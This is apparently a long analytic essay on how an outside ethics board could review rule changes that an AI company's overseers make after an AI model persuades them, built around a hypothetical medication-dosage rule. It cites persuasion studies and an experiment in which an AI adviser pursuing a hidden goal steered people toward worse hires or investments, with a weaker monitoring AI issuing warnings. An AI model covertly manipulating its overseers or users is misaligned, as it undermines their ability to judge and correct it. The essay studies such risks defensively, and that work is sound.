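Researchers submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their grant application. They describe the project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also give principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. The organisers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Overseers who had accepted an AI system's argument would probably be tempted to do the same.

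The institute chooses the projects it wants to fund on their merits, then sends them to a panel of faculty from fields such as philosophy, medicine, sociology and computer science. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one with a different background. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must reply. The panellists' first comments are anonymous, and the chairs handle later exchanges, so that nobody has to criticise a colleague openly.

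The panel can recommend that the institute refuse a grant, but the institute makes the final decision. In its first year the panel reviewed six large projects and 35 small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a reply, then supported all 41 projects. At least one panellist had been interested in vetoing several of the projects.

Some of the replies led to useful commitments. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The panel also worried that a tutor designed to keep students engaged might focus on the students least likely to drop out. The team promised to design its system for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it with diverse groups of students.

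The panel got less from a team that wanted to measure people's stress at work. The researchers had recognised that oppressive employers or governments could misuse the technology but offered no specific protection against misuse. After a meeting and further discussion, they promised to explain the privacy features of their design in all their papers. The panel accepted this, although an employer who wants to monitor stressed workers can easily ignore a paper's advice about privacy.

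### Did the Stanford review change anything?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects and got answers from 23 of the projects. Of the researchers who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Among those who had been through further rounds with the panel, 67% said so.

These figures are self-reported, and researchers may like to think that they listen to ethical advice. Interviews about 15 of the projects suggested a smaller effect. Four researchers could name a specific change they had made, including one who was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six expected the review to shape their later work, and five thought it had changed nothing. The last researcher said the review might have made a difference, but the panel's comments concerned data that the team had already collected.

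The study had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied to the programme partly because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the researchers' earlier attitudes and that some participants may have been unusually interested in ethics.

The panel's written comments are better evidence that it added something. For 26 of the 35 small projects, at least one of the outside panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. A board reviewing the dosage rule would also need to notice such omissions, though these figures don't show that the issues raised were important.

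The prospect of review also made some people think harder before they applied. One engineer described a team spending two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because its members didn't want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. This supports the suspicion that some of the benefit of IRBs also comes before anyone submits a protocol.

Researchers generally liked the process, and everyone who answered the survey said they would go through it again. But 37% of those who had not been required to reply to the panel said they would do so only if it were compulsory. One researcher found the later rounds of questions "a little bit like busy work". A medical researcher doubted that the panel should have much authority over funding unless it also took some of the blame when an approved project went wrong. That worry is reasonable, since reviewers who never face the consequences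 of a bad approval have less reason to be careful.

An AI company could use the same kind of hold without giving a board a veto, by not releasing a rule change until the team had answered the board's questions. In the dosage case, the board might ask how the model would display a dose so that a tired carer couldn't misread the decimal point. The team might then keep the change and add a safeguard, which could be better than either approval or refusal. But a hold only delays a team that is determined to go ahead, and every project at Stanford eventually got through.

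### Outside evaluators and auditors in 2026

AI companies have agreed to more outside scrutiny of their safety work. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable. States have acted too, with an audit law in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California.

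Safety audits check systems and controls. In the dosage case, an auditor could confirm that the right people had voted and kept a record, and that the model passed its safety tests after the change. All of that could be true even if the team had based its vote on a misleading account of what happens to patients at night.

An embedded evaluator might understand the problem better, because she could talk to the team and perhaps read its conversation with the model. She would need explicit permission to do so, enough time to check the model's claims, and some expertise in ethics and home care. A person hired to test a model for dangerous capabilities may not have that expertise.

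Of these arrangements, Stanford's panel does the most to examine people's moral reasoning, since it makes researchers write down their principles and then questions them. But it asks what they will do about a risk, not how they came to believe the risk was large or small. An ethics consultant who interviewed people separately would come closer to finding that out.

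## Could the reviewers be persuaded by the same argument?

The reviewers could probably be persuaded too, if they read the argument in the same way the overseers did. AI systems now change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders, and neither professional experience nor training in ethics seems to give full protection. None of the experiments behind this answer tested persuasion on an ethics board, so applying their results to reviewers is an inference.

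### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to a human and some to an AI system such as Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and nobody told them which. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

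| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost.

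The AI systems seem to have outperformed the debaters by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

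This is a problem for a board. In the dosage case, a reviewer could easily mistake 37 claims about pain at home for thorough research.

### From survey answers to professional judgement

In the fourth experiment, people talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

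Rating a policy or giving 21p is not much like making an overseer's decision. The participants lost little if they were wrong, whereas overseers may have to answer for the result. Overseers also know their subject and can argue with colleagues. But knowledge gave limited protection in the policy experiments, where the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Overseers may also work with the same model every day, which could make them trust it more than they would trust a stranger in a chat window.

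Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the same people again after a median of ten months and found that the AI's effect on their policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But boards don't take ten months to vote, so the AI's argument could still be influencing reviewers when they decide.

Studies of medical staff come closer to professional judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct,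 but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of those cases wrong. An overseer might be more careful than a radiologist with 50 images to get through. But a radiologist can check the suggestion against the image, and the team in the dosage case has no image to use.

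Asking an AI to explain itself may not help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently stop clinicians from accepting wrong recommendations and occasionally make them trust those recommendations more.

### Arguments about right and wrong

People might hold on to their moral views more firmly than their views on policy. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and then judged them again.

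Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how strongly towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. A second experiment found that such shifts also affected people's views on social policies.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who came back, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only 26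 people had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants rated the persuading chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, but that rating is an indirect measure of what they noticed.

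Some people reverse their verdict after an AI argues against it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. After reading an AI's counterargument, 32% changed their answer about diverting the trolley with a switch, and 37% changed their answer about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. A few might have changed their minds without it.

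Distrusting AI doesn't prevent reviewers from being persuaded by the same argument. A summary of *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports that participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move towards the AI's advice. Reviewers who believe a chatbot couldn't persuade them may therefore be wrong.

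### Does training in ethics protect?

Ethics experts do not seem to find AI moral advice obviously worse than a philosopher's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answers to dilemmas in his New York Times column, The Ethicist, with GPT-4's answers in a similar style. Seventeen academics and clergy took part without knowing who had written each answer. Those who had to choose between the two answers preferred the AI's 55.5% of the time, but with so few people, that is too close to half to show a real preference. The result is also not evidence that AI could mislead these experts, because its advice may well have been good.

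Experiments on professional philosophers are more worrying. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The order should not matter, but it changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as the comparison groups'. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. They seem to have adjusted their principles to fit judgements that the order had influenced.

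A second paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested wording as well as order. One case was a version of a famous puzzle about a disease that will kill 600 people. People tend to like a programme that will certainly save 200 of them, and to dislike the same programme when it is described as letting 400 die. Philosophers were as vulnerable to this as academics in other fields. Neither specialist knowledge of the issue nor being made to pause and consider other versions or descriptions of the case reduced the effect. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed the findings on order.

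These results don't prove that waiting is useless, because a pause during a questionnaire is much shorter than a night's sleep. The results also concern verdicts on short, artificial cases. An ethicist who is as sensitive to wording as anyone else may still be better at spotting a missing premise, which reviewers of an AI's argument would need to do. But the model in the dosage case controls how the problem is described and what is mentioned first. If it begins with a dying man in pain at three in the morning and doesn't mention overdoses until the ninth paragraph, a philosopher is probably no harder to persuade than an engineer.

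### Are ethicists entitled to overrule anyone?

Peter Singer argued in a 1972 article, *Moral Experts*, that moral philosophers have advantages in deciding what is right. They understand moral concepts, know how to test an argument, and can spend their working day gathering facts and thinking about a problem. Other things being equal, he thought, they should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without the training or the time.

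Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, disagrees with Singer's view, though he rejects some of the usual objections to it, including that philosophers disagree too much among themselves to be experts. He argues instead that philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by. He accepts that philosophers may be better at developing those shared judgements into a full theory, but he thinks respect for autonomy and democracy should make philosophers reluctant to have others defer to them.

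The dispute is still open. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, tried to refute Archard's main argument. *The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* (2014) takes the middle position that, all else being equal, bioethicists' moral views are more likely than other people's to be correct, but that this is useful only in a fairly limited class of cases.

If Singer is right, a board of ethicists could overrule the team in the dosage case because the ethicists are more likely to be correct. But two of the advantages he lists are time and information, and a company could give those to a nurse or a retired teacher. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results also weaken the case for deferring to a philosopher's immediate reaction, rather than her analysis.

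If Archard is right, a degree in philosophy doesn't entitle anyone to overrule a group of competent adults on a moral question. A board could still claim authority on other grounds. When a judge has a personal interest in a case, another judge takes over, though nobody assumes the second judge knows more law. Similarly, a board could overrule the team because an interested party may have distorted the team's judgement but not the board's. This seems the better basis for a board that reviews decisions made after AI persuasion, and it would let non-philosophers sit as full members. But the board loses this claim to authority if the same argument has also persuaded its members.

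### When more reviewers help

Adding reviewers can make a board more or less reliable. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose an unsound argument misleads each reviewer with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it misleads a majority of five is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that it misleads exactly three, exactly four and all five.

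| Chance of misleading each reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |

A bigger board is safer if each reviewer is right more often than not, but it is also more likely to accept an argument good enough to mislead most people, and its approval will then look more impressive.

The company could require all five reviewers to agree before it changes a rule. An argument that misleads each reviewer 60% of the time would then get through only 8% of the time. But this requirement would also block more sound arguments. If a sound argument convinces each reviewer 80% of the time, it gets through 94% of the time by majority vote but only 33% of the time by unanimous vote.

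Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If an argument always misleads either all the reviewers or none of them, five are no better than one. In practice, reviewers would share some mistakes but not others. Suppose that 20% of unsound arguments mislead every reviewer because they contain an omission that none can notice, and that each reviewer independently has a 12.5% chance of being misled by each of the rest. Each reviewer still misjudges 30% of unsound arguments. A majority of five misjudges 21%, compared with 16% under full independence, and adding more reviewers could not bring this below 20%.

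Reviewers with different sources of information are likely to share fewer mistakes. In the dosage case, the board could include a pharmacist, a night nurse and a carer who has misread a label, each of whom knows things that did not come from the model.

### Should reviewers read the argument?

Reviewers who read the AI's argument may come to believe it for the same reasons the overseers did, but they can't tell whether it is sound without reading it. Any company that sets up a board will have to decide whether reviewers should see the argument, or find some compromise.

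There is a strong case for letting the reviewers read the model's argument. Their job is to find what is wrong with the overseers' reasons, which came from the model. They can't notice that decimal points are missing from the argument unless they know what is in it. The argument may also contain a moral point that nobody at the company had considered, for instance that a firm that refuses to answer a carer shares responsibility for the pain that follows. A board that never hears this point may reject a good change without knowing why anyone wanted it.

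Reading a transcript is also probably less dangerous than having the conversation, because the model can't answer a reviewer's doubts as they come up, the way it did with the overseers.

The persuasion experiments give reviewers a reason not to read the argument. People rarely noticed false claims, and changes in their moral views lasted at least two weeks. If reading the argument distorted the team's judgement, having the reviewers read it too removes the main reason to consult them. They could instead ask, without seeing the argument, what would happen if the model answered questions about doses, and gather evidence from pharmacists and carers. This would also keep them from depending on documents the applicant supplied.

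Hiding the argument from the reviewers may not be enough, however. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) asked 663 people about everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. An AI adviser recommended the selfish option and gave plausible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The recommendation was about as persuasive without reasons as with plausible ones. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, pushed people the other way.

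Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough. If reviewers do the same, just knowing that the model recommended lifting the rule would have some influence on the board. The company would have to hide the recommendation as well as the argument, which would be difficult if the board reviewed only changes that a model had recommended.

The same experiment supports letting reviewers see the argument, since people did react against bad reasons when they recognized them as bad. But absurd reasons are easy to recognize, and a capable model that is mistaken about the dosage rule will probably give reasons that seem sensible, some of which may be true.

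Suppose the overseers accept 40 good changes and 40 bad ones, as in the earlier example. Reviewers who read the arguments might approve 36 of the good changes and 20 of the bad ones. Reviewers who don't read them might be more cautious and approve 24 of the good changes and eight of the bad ones.

| Reviewers | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Share of approved changes that are good |
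|---|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| Do not read it | 24 | 8 | 75% |

The second board's approvals are more reliable, but it blocks 12 more good changes. Which board is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Nobody has measured the real numbers for either kind of board, and a company could not choose well between them without rough estimates.

### AI tools for ethics reviewers

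Reviewers could also use an AI system to examine the argument. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists uses of AI that researchers have proposed or tested for research ethics boards, including checking that an application is complete, summarising a study's aims, comparing a protocol with regulations, and looking for conflicts with a board's past decisions.

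Tests so far are modest. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, asked GPT-4o to extract facts from Japanese research documents. With customised instructions, it described the study's design, risks and benefits correctly in all ten trials, and the study's background and aims in eight. It also listed the same two benefits every time, whereas with ordinary instructions the number varied from three to eight. One person assessed the answers, and the researchers did not compare them with a human board's work. They tested only whether the AI could find information, and left testing its ethical judgement for later.

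*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype that offers ethical judgements. A social scientist submits a research proposal, and Claude Sonnet 4 returns a report within about a minute, with a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggested improvements. Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee in Austria, wants researchers to use it before they apply for ethics approval, but opposes automating the committee's decision. The reasons include invented facts, hidden reasoning, and different answers to the same proposal. Committee members may also think less carefully if they believe an AI has already done the work.

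An AI tool that helps a board review decisions made after AI persuasion may also make the same mistake as the system that persuaded the overseers, although this is an inference. If the model in the dosage case underestimates how often tired people misread a label, because its training data contains little about them, a second copy of the model will probably underestimate it too. The second copy's agreement would then add almost no evidence that the first was right.

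Using another company's model would only partly help. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, all from different companies, favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". A board that asked such a tool "Should we lift the rule?" might therefore get a different answer from one that asked "Should we keep it?" Reviewers could ask both questions and treat a "no" to each as a sign that the tool's answers are not useful.

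AI tools are probably safer when reviewers ask them for a list of things to check than when they ask for a verdict. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to identify each factual claim in their conversations and check it against web sources. A board could do the same with the model's 37 claims about pain at home, and a person could then read the sources for the most important ones. This would catch many false statements, but it would miss the risk of the carer misreading a decimal point if the model never mentioned it, so someone would still have to ask what was missing.

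## How could an outside board review a decision made after AI persuasion?

No company is known to run a board that reviews decisions made after AI persuasion. Any procedure for one, including the steps below for the dosage case, is therefore an inference from how other committees work, though some parts come from published proposals.

The company would first have to decide what to ask its reviewers. They could judge whether lifting the dosage rule is right or whether the team reached its decision fairly. A fair decision would mean that somebody had checked the facts, the team had heard the serious objections, and the model had not deceived anyone.

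### Judging the decision or how the team reached it

A team can reach a right decision unfairly or a wrong one fairly. The model might have invented a statistic about patients in pain to argue against a rule that really is bad. Or the model might have been honest, and the team might have checked everything and still chosen wrongly.

The evidence on committees supports asking about fairness. Committees seem able to notice gaps in evidence, but there is much less sign that they can settle moral disagreements. In GAO's undercover test, two boards stopped the fake device by asking for the missing evidence. IRB chairs split over the drug study even though they all knew its risk of death.

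An experiment on manipulation also supports looking at the process. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to an AI adviser. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate, and it succeeded 65.4% of the time. Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker AI model that read the conversation as it happened and privately warned them of possible manipulation. The warden could not block anything, but with its warnings the hidden goals succeeded only 30.4% of the time.

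When the adviser was honest, however, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warden like this does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. It performed worst in the hiring task, where it often flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. None of the four tasks was a moral one, but moral arguments are full of similar trade-offs, so reviewers who look for manipulation in them would probably raise many false alarms.

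A board that asked only about fairness could also end up just checking paperwork, as IRBs sometimes do with consent forms. A team could then satisfy the board with reports that the model had helped to write.

The reviewers should therefore consider only whether a careful person, knowing what is now known, could decide to lift this rule. If the answer is plainly no, they should refuse. Otherwise the moral choice stays with the team. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a similar limit for the licensed outside bodies that some US states want to assess AI systems. Evaluators would check a system against requirements set by others, and would not decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation.

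### What sets off a review

Review can't depend on the team asking for it. Even a rule requiring review of every change the model argued for would miss some changes it influenced, because a model can persuade people without arguing openly. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to act as an ethics coach "with neutral position", to raise ethical concerns through questions and comparisons, and not to state which way it was pushing, so a transcript might contain no argument at all.

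It would be safer to trigger a review whenever a rule is changed soon after overseers discuss it with the model. Software could compare the log of rule changes with the log of conversations, so nobody would have to admit they were persuaded. The team could still avoid review by discussing the rule with another company's model at home.

A trigger this broad would catch far more cases than a board could examine carefully. Hospital ethics consultants average only about 2.5 cases a year each, according to estimates in Fox and colleagues' national survey. Suppose an AI company makes 200 such rule changes a year, and each review takes three people 20 hours each. The reviews would take 12,000 hours a year, or about seven people working full time. Reviewing only the 20 most serious changes would take 1,200 hours.

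Kalkar and colleagues would reserve outside evaluation for cases that meet certain criteria, including how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how many vulnerable people it could affect. A company could sort its rule changes in a similar way:

| If the change is wrong, the harm would be | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | Answers become too short | The board checks a random tenth afterwards |
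| Minor and irreversible | The model deletes old chats that some users wanted | One reviewer, who can refer it to the full board |
| Serious and reversible | The model locks small businesses out of their accounts | The full board, which may allow a limited release meanwhile |
| Serious and irreversible | The dosage rule | The full board, before any release |

The company has to consider whether it can reverse the harm from a change, even when the change itself is easy to undo. It could restore the dosage rule in minutes, but that would not help someone who had already died of an overdose.

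Neither the team nor the model should sort the changes, for the same reason that researchers should not decide whether their own studies are exempt from review. The random checks would catch some mistakes. If five of 150 changes labeled minor belonged in a more serious category, checking a random tenth of the 150 would find at least one of the five about 41% of the time.

### What the team sends

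The board needs complete records of the team's conversations with the model, including any that members had separately. It also needs the version of the model, the old rule, and the reasons for that rule. Whoever wrote the dosage rule two years ago may have known about a case that the current team has never heard of.

The company may not have all of this. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and could not give state auditors credible, complete or timely records. If the company in the dosage case rents its model from a developer, it should arrange access to the logs before it needs them.

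Reviewers should also write down what evidence would count, and how much they would need, before anyone collects it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, says that stating in advance how a trial will assess harms helps to identify and deter selective reporting, and that published trials have often departed substantially from their plans. In the dosage case, the board might decide to reject the change if more than one carer in 500 misreads a test dose. Without a number fixed beforehand, the team could use the model to help justify accepting almost any result.

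Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to return a finding of insufficient evidence when the records have gaps. A board that could only approve or refuse might feel it had to give the team the benefit of the doubt. If the board can also find the evidence insufficient, the team gains nothing by withholding records.

### What reviewers see first

Reviewers can't tell what was wrong with the model's argument without reading it, but reading it may mislead them too. The company could partly avoid this problem by having reviewers assess the decision before they read the argument.

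The reviewers would first see only the old rule, the original reasons for it, and the proposed change. They would talk to pharmacists, night nurses and carers. Each reviewer would then separately list what could go wrong under either rule and write down a provisional view. They would read the conversation with the model only after that, and each would record whether it had changed their mind and why. Then they would meet and vote.

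The reviewers' lists would probably be the most useful product of the exercise. If four of five reviewers had listed misread decimal points and the conversation never mentioned them, the board would have good evidence that the team decided without knowing something important. The board wouldn't need to prove that the model meant to mislead anyone.

The recorded changes of mind are harder to interpret. If most reviewers switched sides after reading the conversation and none could name a new fact, the board should be suspicious, although a good moral argument doesn't always contain a new fact.

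Reviewers who follow this order might be biased toward refusing, because they would hear about the risks and the old rule before the case for changing it, and first impressions tend to stick. To offset this, the company could ask half the reviewers to start by interviewing carers who had been turned away, and the other half to start with the pharmacists.

### The power to refuse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose committees that could block the transfer or use of AI research for purposes such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They model these committees partly on IRBs. Their sample charter for a university has eight members: three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Five votes block a project. The committee has 30 days to decide and must publish its decision.

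Several parts of this proposal would transfer well to the dosage case. Sahoo and colleagues want written triggers for a veto, so that a committee can't refuse something merely because it dislikes it, and legal protection for people who say no. With a binding veto, Axon's board also wouldn't have had to resign to be heard.

Their evidence that vetoes work is thin. They write that IRBs "have demonstrably constrained research harms", but they cite no data for this, and nobody has measured it. Their other evidence is a mathematical model in which responsibility spreads across a chain of people until hardly anyone can enforce it. With their default of six people, about 13% of responsibility is enforceable without a veto, and 100% with one. But they assumed the 100%, so the model can't show that a real veto would achieve anything close to that.

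Their voting rule suits their purpose of leaving most research alone, but it would also be a mistake for reviewing decisions made after AI persuasion. A project goes ahead unless five of the eight members object. If an unsound argument misleads each member 40% of the time, independently, it gets past this committee 41% of the time. Requiring five votes to approve a change would reduce that to 17%. A sound argument that convinces each member 80% of the time would still pass 94% of the time, down from 99%.

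The board in the dosage case should therefore need a majority of all its members to approve a new rule, and the old rule should stay in force until they do. The board should be able to attach conditions or ask for missing evidence as well as refuse. It should also have to give reasons for approving, which IRBs mostly don't.

The board's approval should not protect the company in court the way approval protects hospitals in Texas. Connecticut has just created a pilot scheme in which companies that pass an outside assessment can get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This benefit may encourage companies to take part, but it carries the same risk as the Texas law.

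### A limited release with rules for stopping it

The board may not have to choose between releasing a change to everyone and blocking it. People who run clinical trials have a similar problem when early results come in, and many large trials have a data monitoring committee to help. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes this as a group of experts who regularly review an ongoing trial's results and advise the sponsor on whether to continue. Advisers to the NIH recommended such committees in 1967 because people closely involved in a trial may not be objective about its early results. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) would replace the 2006 guidance but is still a draft.

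These committees usually see much more of a trial's results than its leaders do. CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, recommends that committees see all the results for each treatment group from the start. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics, the leaders learn only whether the committee recommends continuing. The FDA reasons that organisers who know the early results cannot keep them from influencing any changes they make to the trial.

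Many committees also have stopping rules written before the first patient enrolled. The protocol of a cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, calls for the trial to end after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of those in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher. The trial's leaders make the final decision, but if they don't follow the committee's advice, they have to tell the ethics committee.

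A company could do something similar with the dosage rule. It might let the model answer dosage questions from 2,000 randomly chosen carers, keep the old rule for another 2,000, and have an outside committee count the serious dosing errors in each group. Neither the team nor the model would see the counts, so they couldn't explain away a worrying early result or stop the test because of a flattering one.

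The stopping rule should depend on the consequences of stopping too soon. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, the committee works on the principle that halting the trial may require a difference of at least three standard errors. (A standard error measures how much a result is likely to vary by chance.) If four carers made serious errors under the old rule, 19 would have to make them under the new rule to reach that threshold. A high threshold makes sense when stopping too soon would leave doctors without an answer, but this one would be far too high for a chatbot, since the company can restore the old rule while it investigates. The company might pause at ten errors against four, even though that difference could easily be due to chance.

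The FDA suggests that short trials can include "pauses", so that the committee sees one group of patients' results before the next group joins. The company could likewise start with 200 carers.

Counting errors would require somebody to phone the families to find out what the carers did. The company would then be running something very like a clinical trial, so it should take the plan to an IRB first. The board could also learn from the count how rare a death is, but not whether relief for many patients justifies it.

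### Deadlines and appeals

Sahoo and colleagues think that a review of 30 to 60 days is modest in research that takes years, but it would seem long to a patient in pain. For the dosage case, a company might aim to classify the change within a day and get a decision from the full board within two weeks, with one extension if the evidence takes longer to collect.

The rule for what happens when the board misses its deadline matters more than the number of days it gets. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the team can get its change through by answering questions slowly. If it counts as refusal, a timid board can block a good change without giving a reason. A better default would keep the old rule in force but require the board to publish what it is still waiting for and from whom. The team shouldn't control the timetable, because AI developers have reportedly given outside evaluators very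 little time.

Unlike researchers turned down by an IRB, the team should probably be able to appeal to an outside body, but not to choose another board freely. Sahoo and colleagues would allow an appeal to a separate body that can reverse a decision for procedural or factual errors, and would have every veto reconsidered once a year. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a panel that had no part in the original evaluation, paid from a reserve that neither the company nor the first evaluators can block.

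People who think an approval was wrong also need a way to appeal. The protocol for *ADEPT*, a trial of feeding methods, lets anyone associated with the study write to its monitoring committee about possible harm. In the dosage case, the junior engineer with doubts or a hospice nurse who had seen a bad answer could write to the board.

The model might also be asked to write the team's appeal. A ban on this would be hard to enforce, but the board could require the team to disclose any help from the model and include that conversation in the record. Otherwise, the appeal would give the model a second chance to persuade someone.

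### Who sits on the board and who pays for it

Anyone who sets up an ethics board at an AI company has to settle its responsibilities, its structure, its members, its way of making decisions and its resources. For the dosage case, the precedents suggest roughly these answers:

| Design choice | A plausible answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Check how the team decided, and refuse only plainly unreasonable changes | Committees are better at noticing missing evidence than at settling moral disputes |
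| Structure | A separate body whose approval the release software requires | Axon announced its drone plan without consulting its board |
| Members | A pharmacist, a night nurse, a carer, an ethicist and an engineer with no ties to the team | People with different knowledge are less likely to share a mistake |
| Decisions | Separate written views, then a majority of all members to approve | A few members often dominate a discussion |
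| Resources | Several years' money in advance, with a budget for the board's own research | Boards otherwise depend on those they review for fees and facts |

The five choices make a good checklist, but a company could handle all of them well and still end up with inadequate reviews of decisions made after AI persuasion. Because the choices apply to any ethics board, they don't cover what triggers a review or what the reviewers read first. The choices also involve trade-offs. A separate body is harder for managers to silence, but it knows less about how the company works and will take longer to learn this.

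Kalkar and colleagues go further than a multi-year contract and propose a law that would make AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. They compare the present arrangement to the market for credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. With a common fund, AI companies couldn't look for a more favorable evaluator in this way. The recent state laws don't create such a fund, and they mostly concern the risks of AI systems rather than how overseers make decisions.

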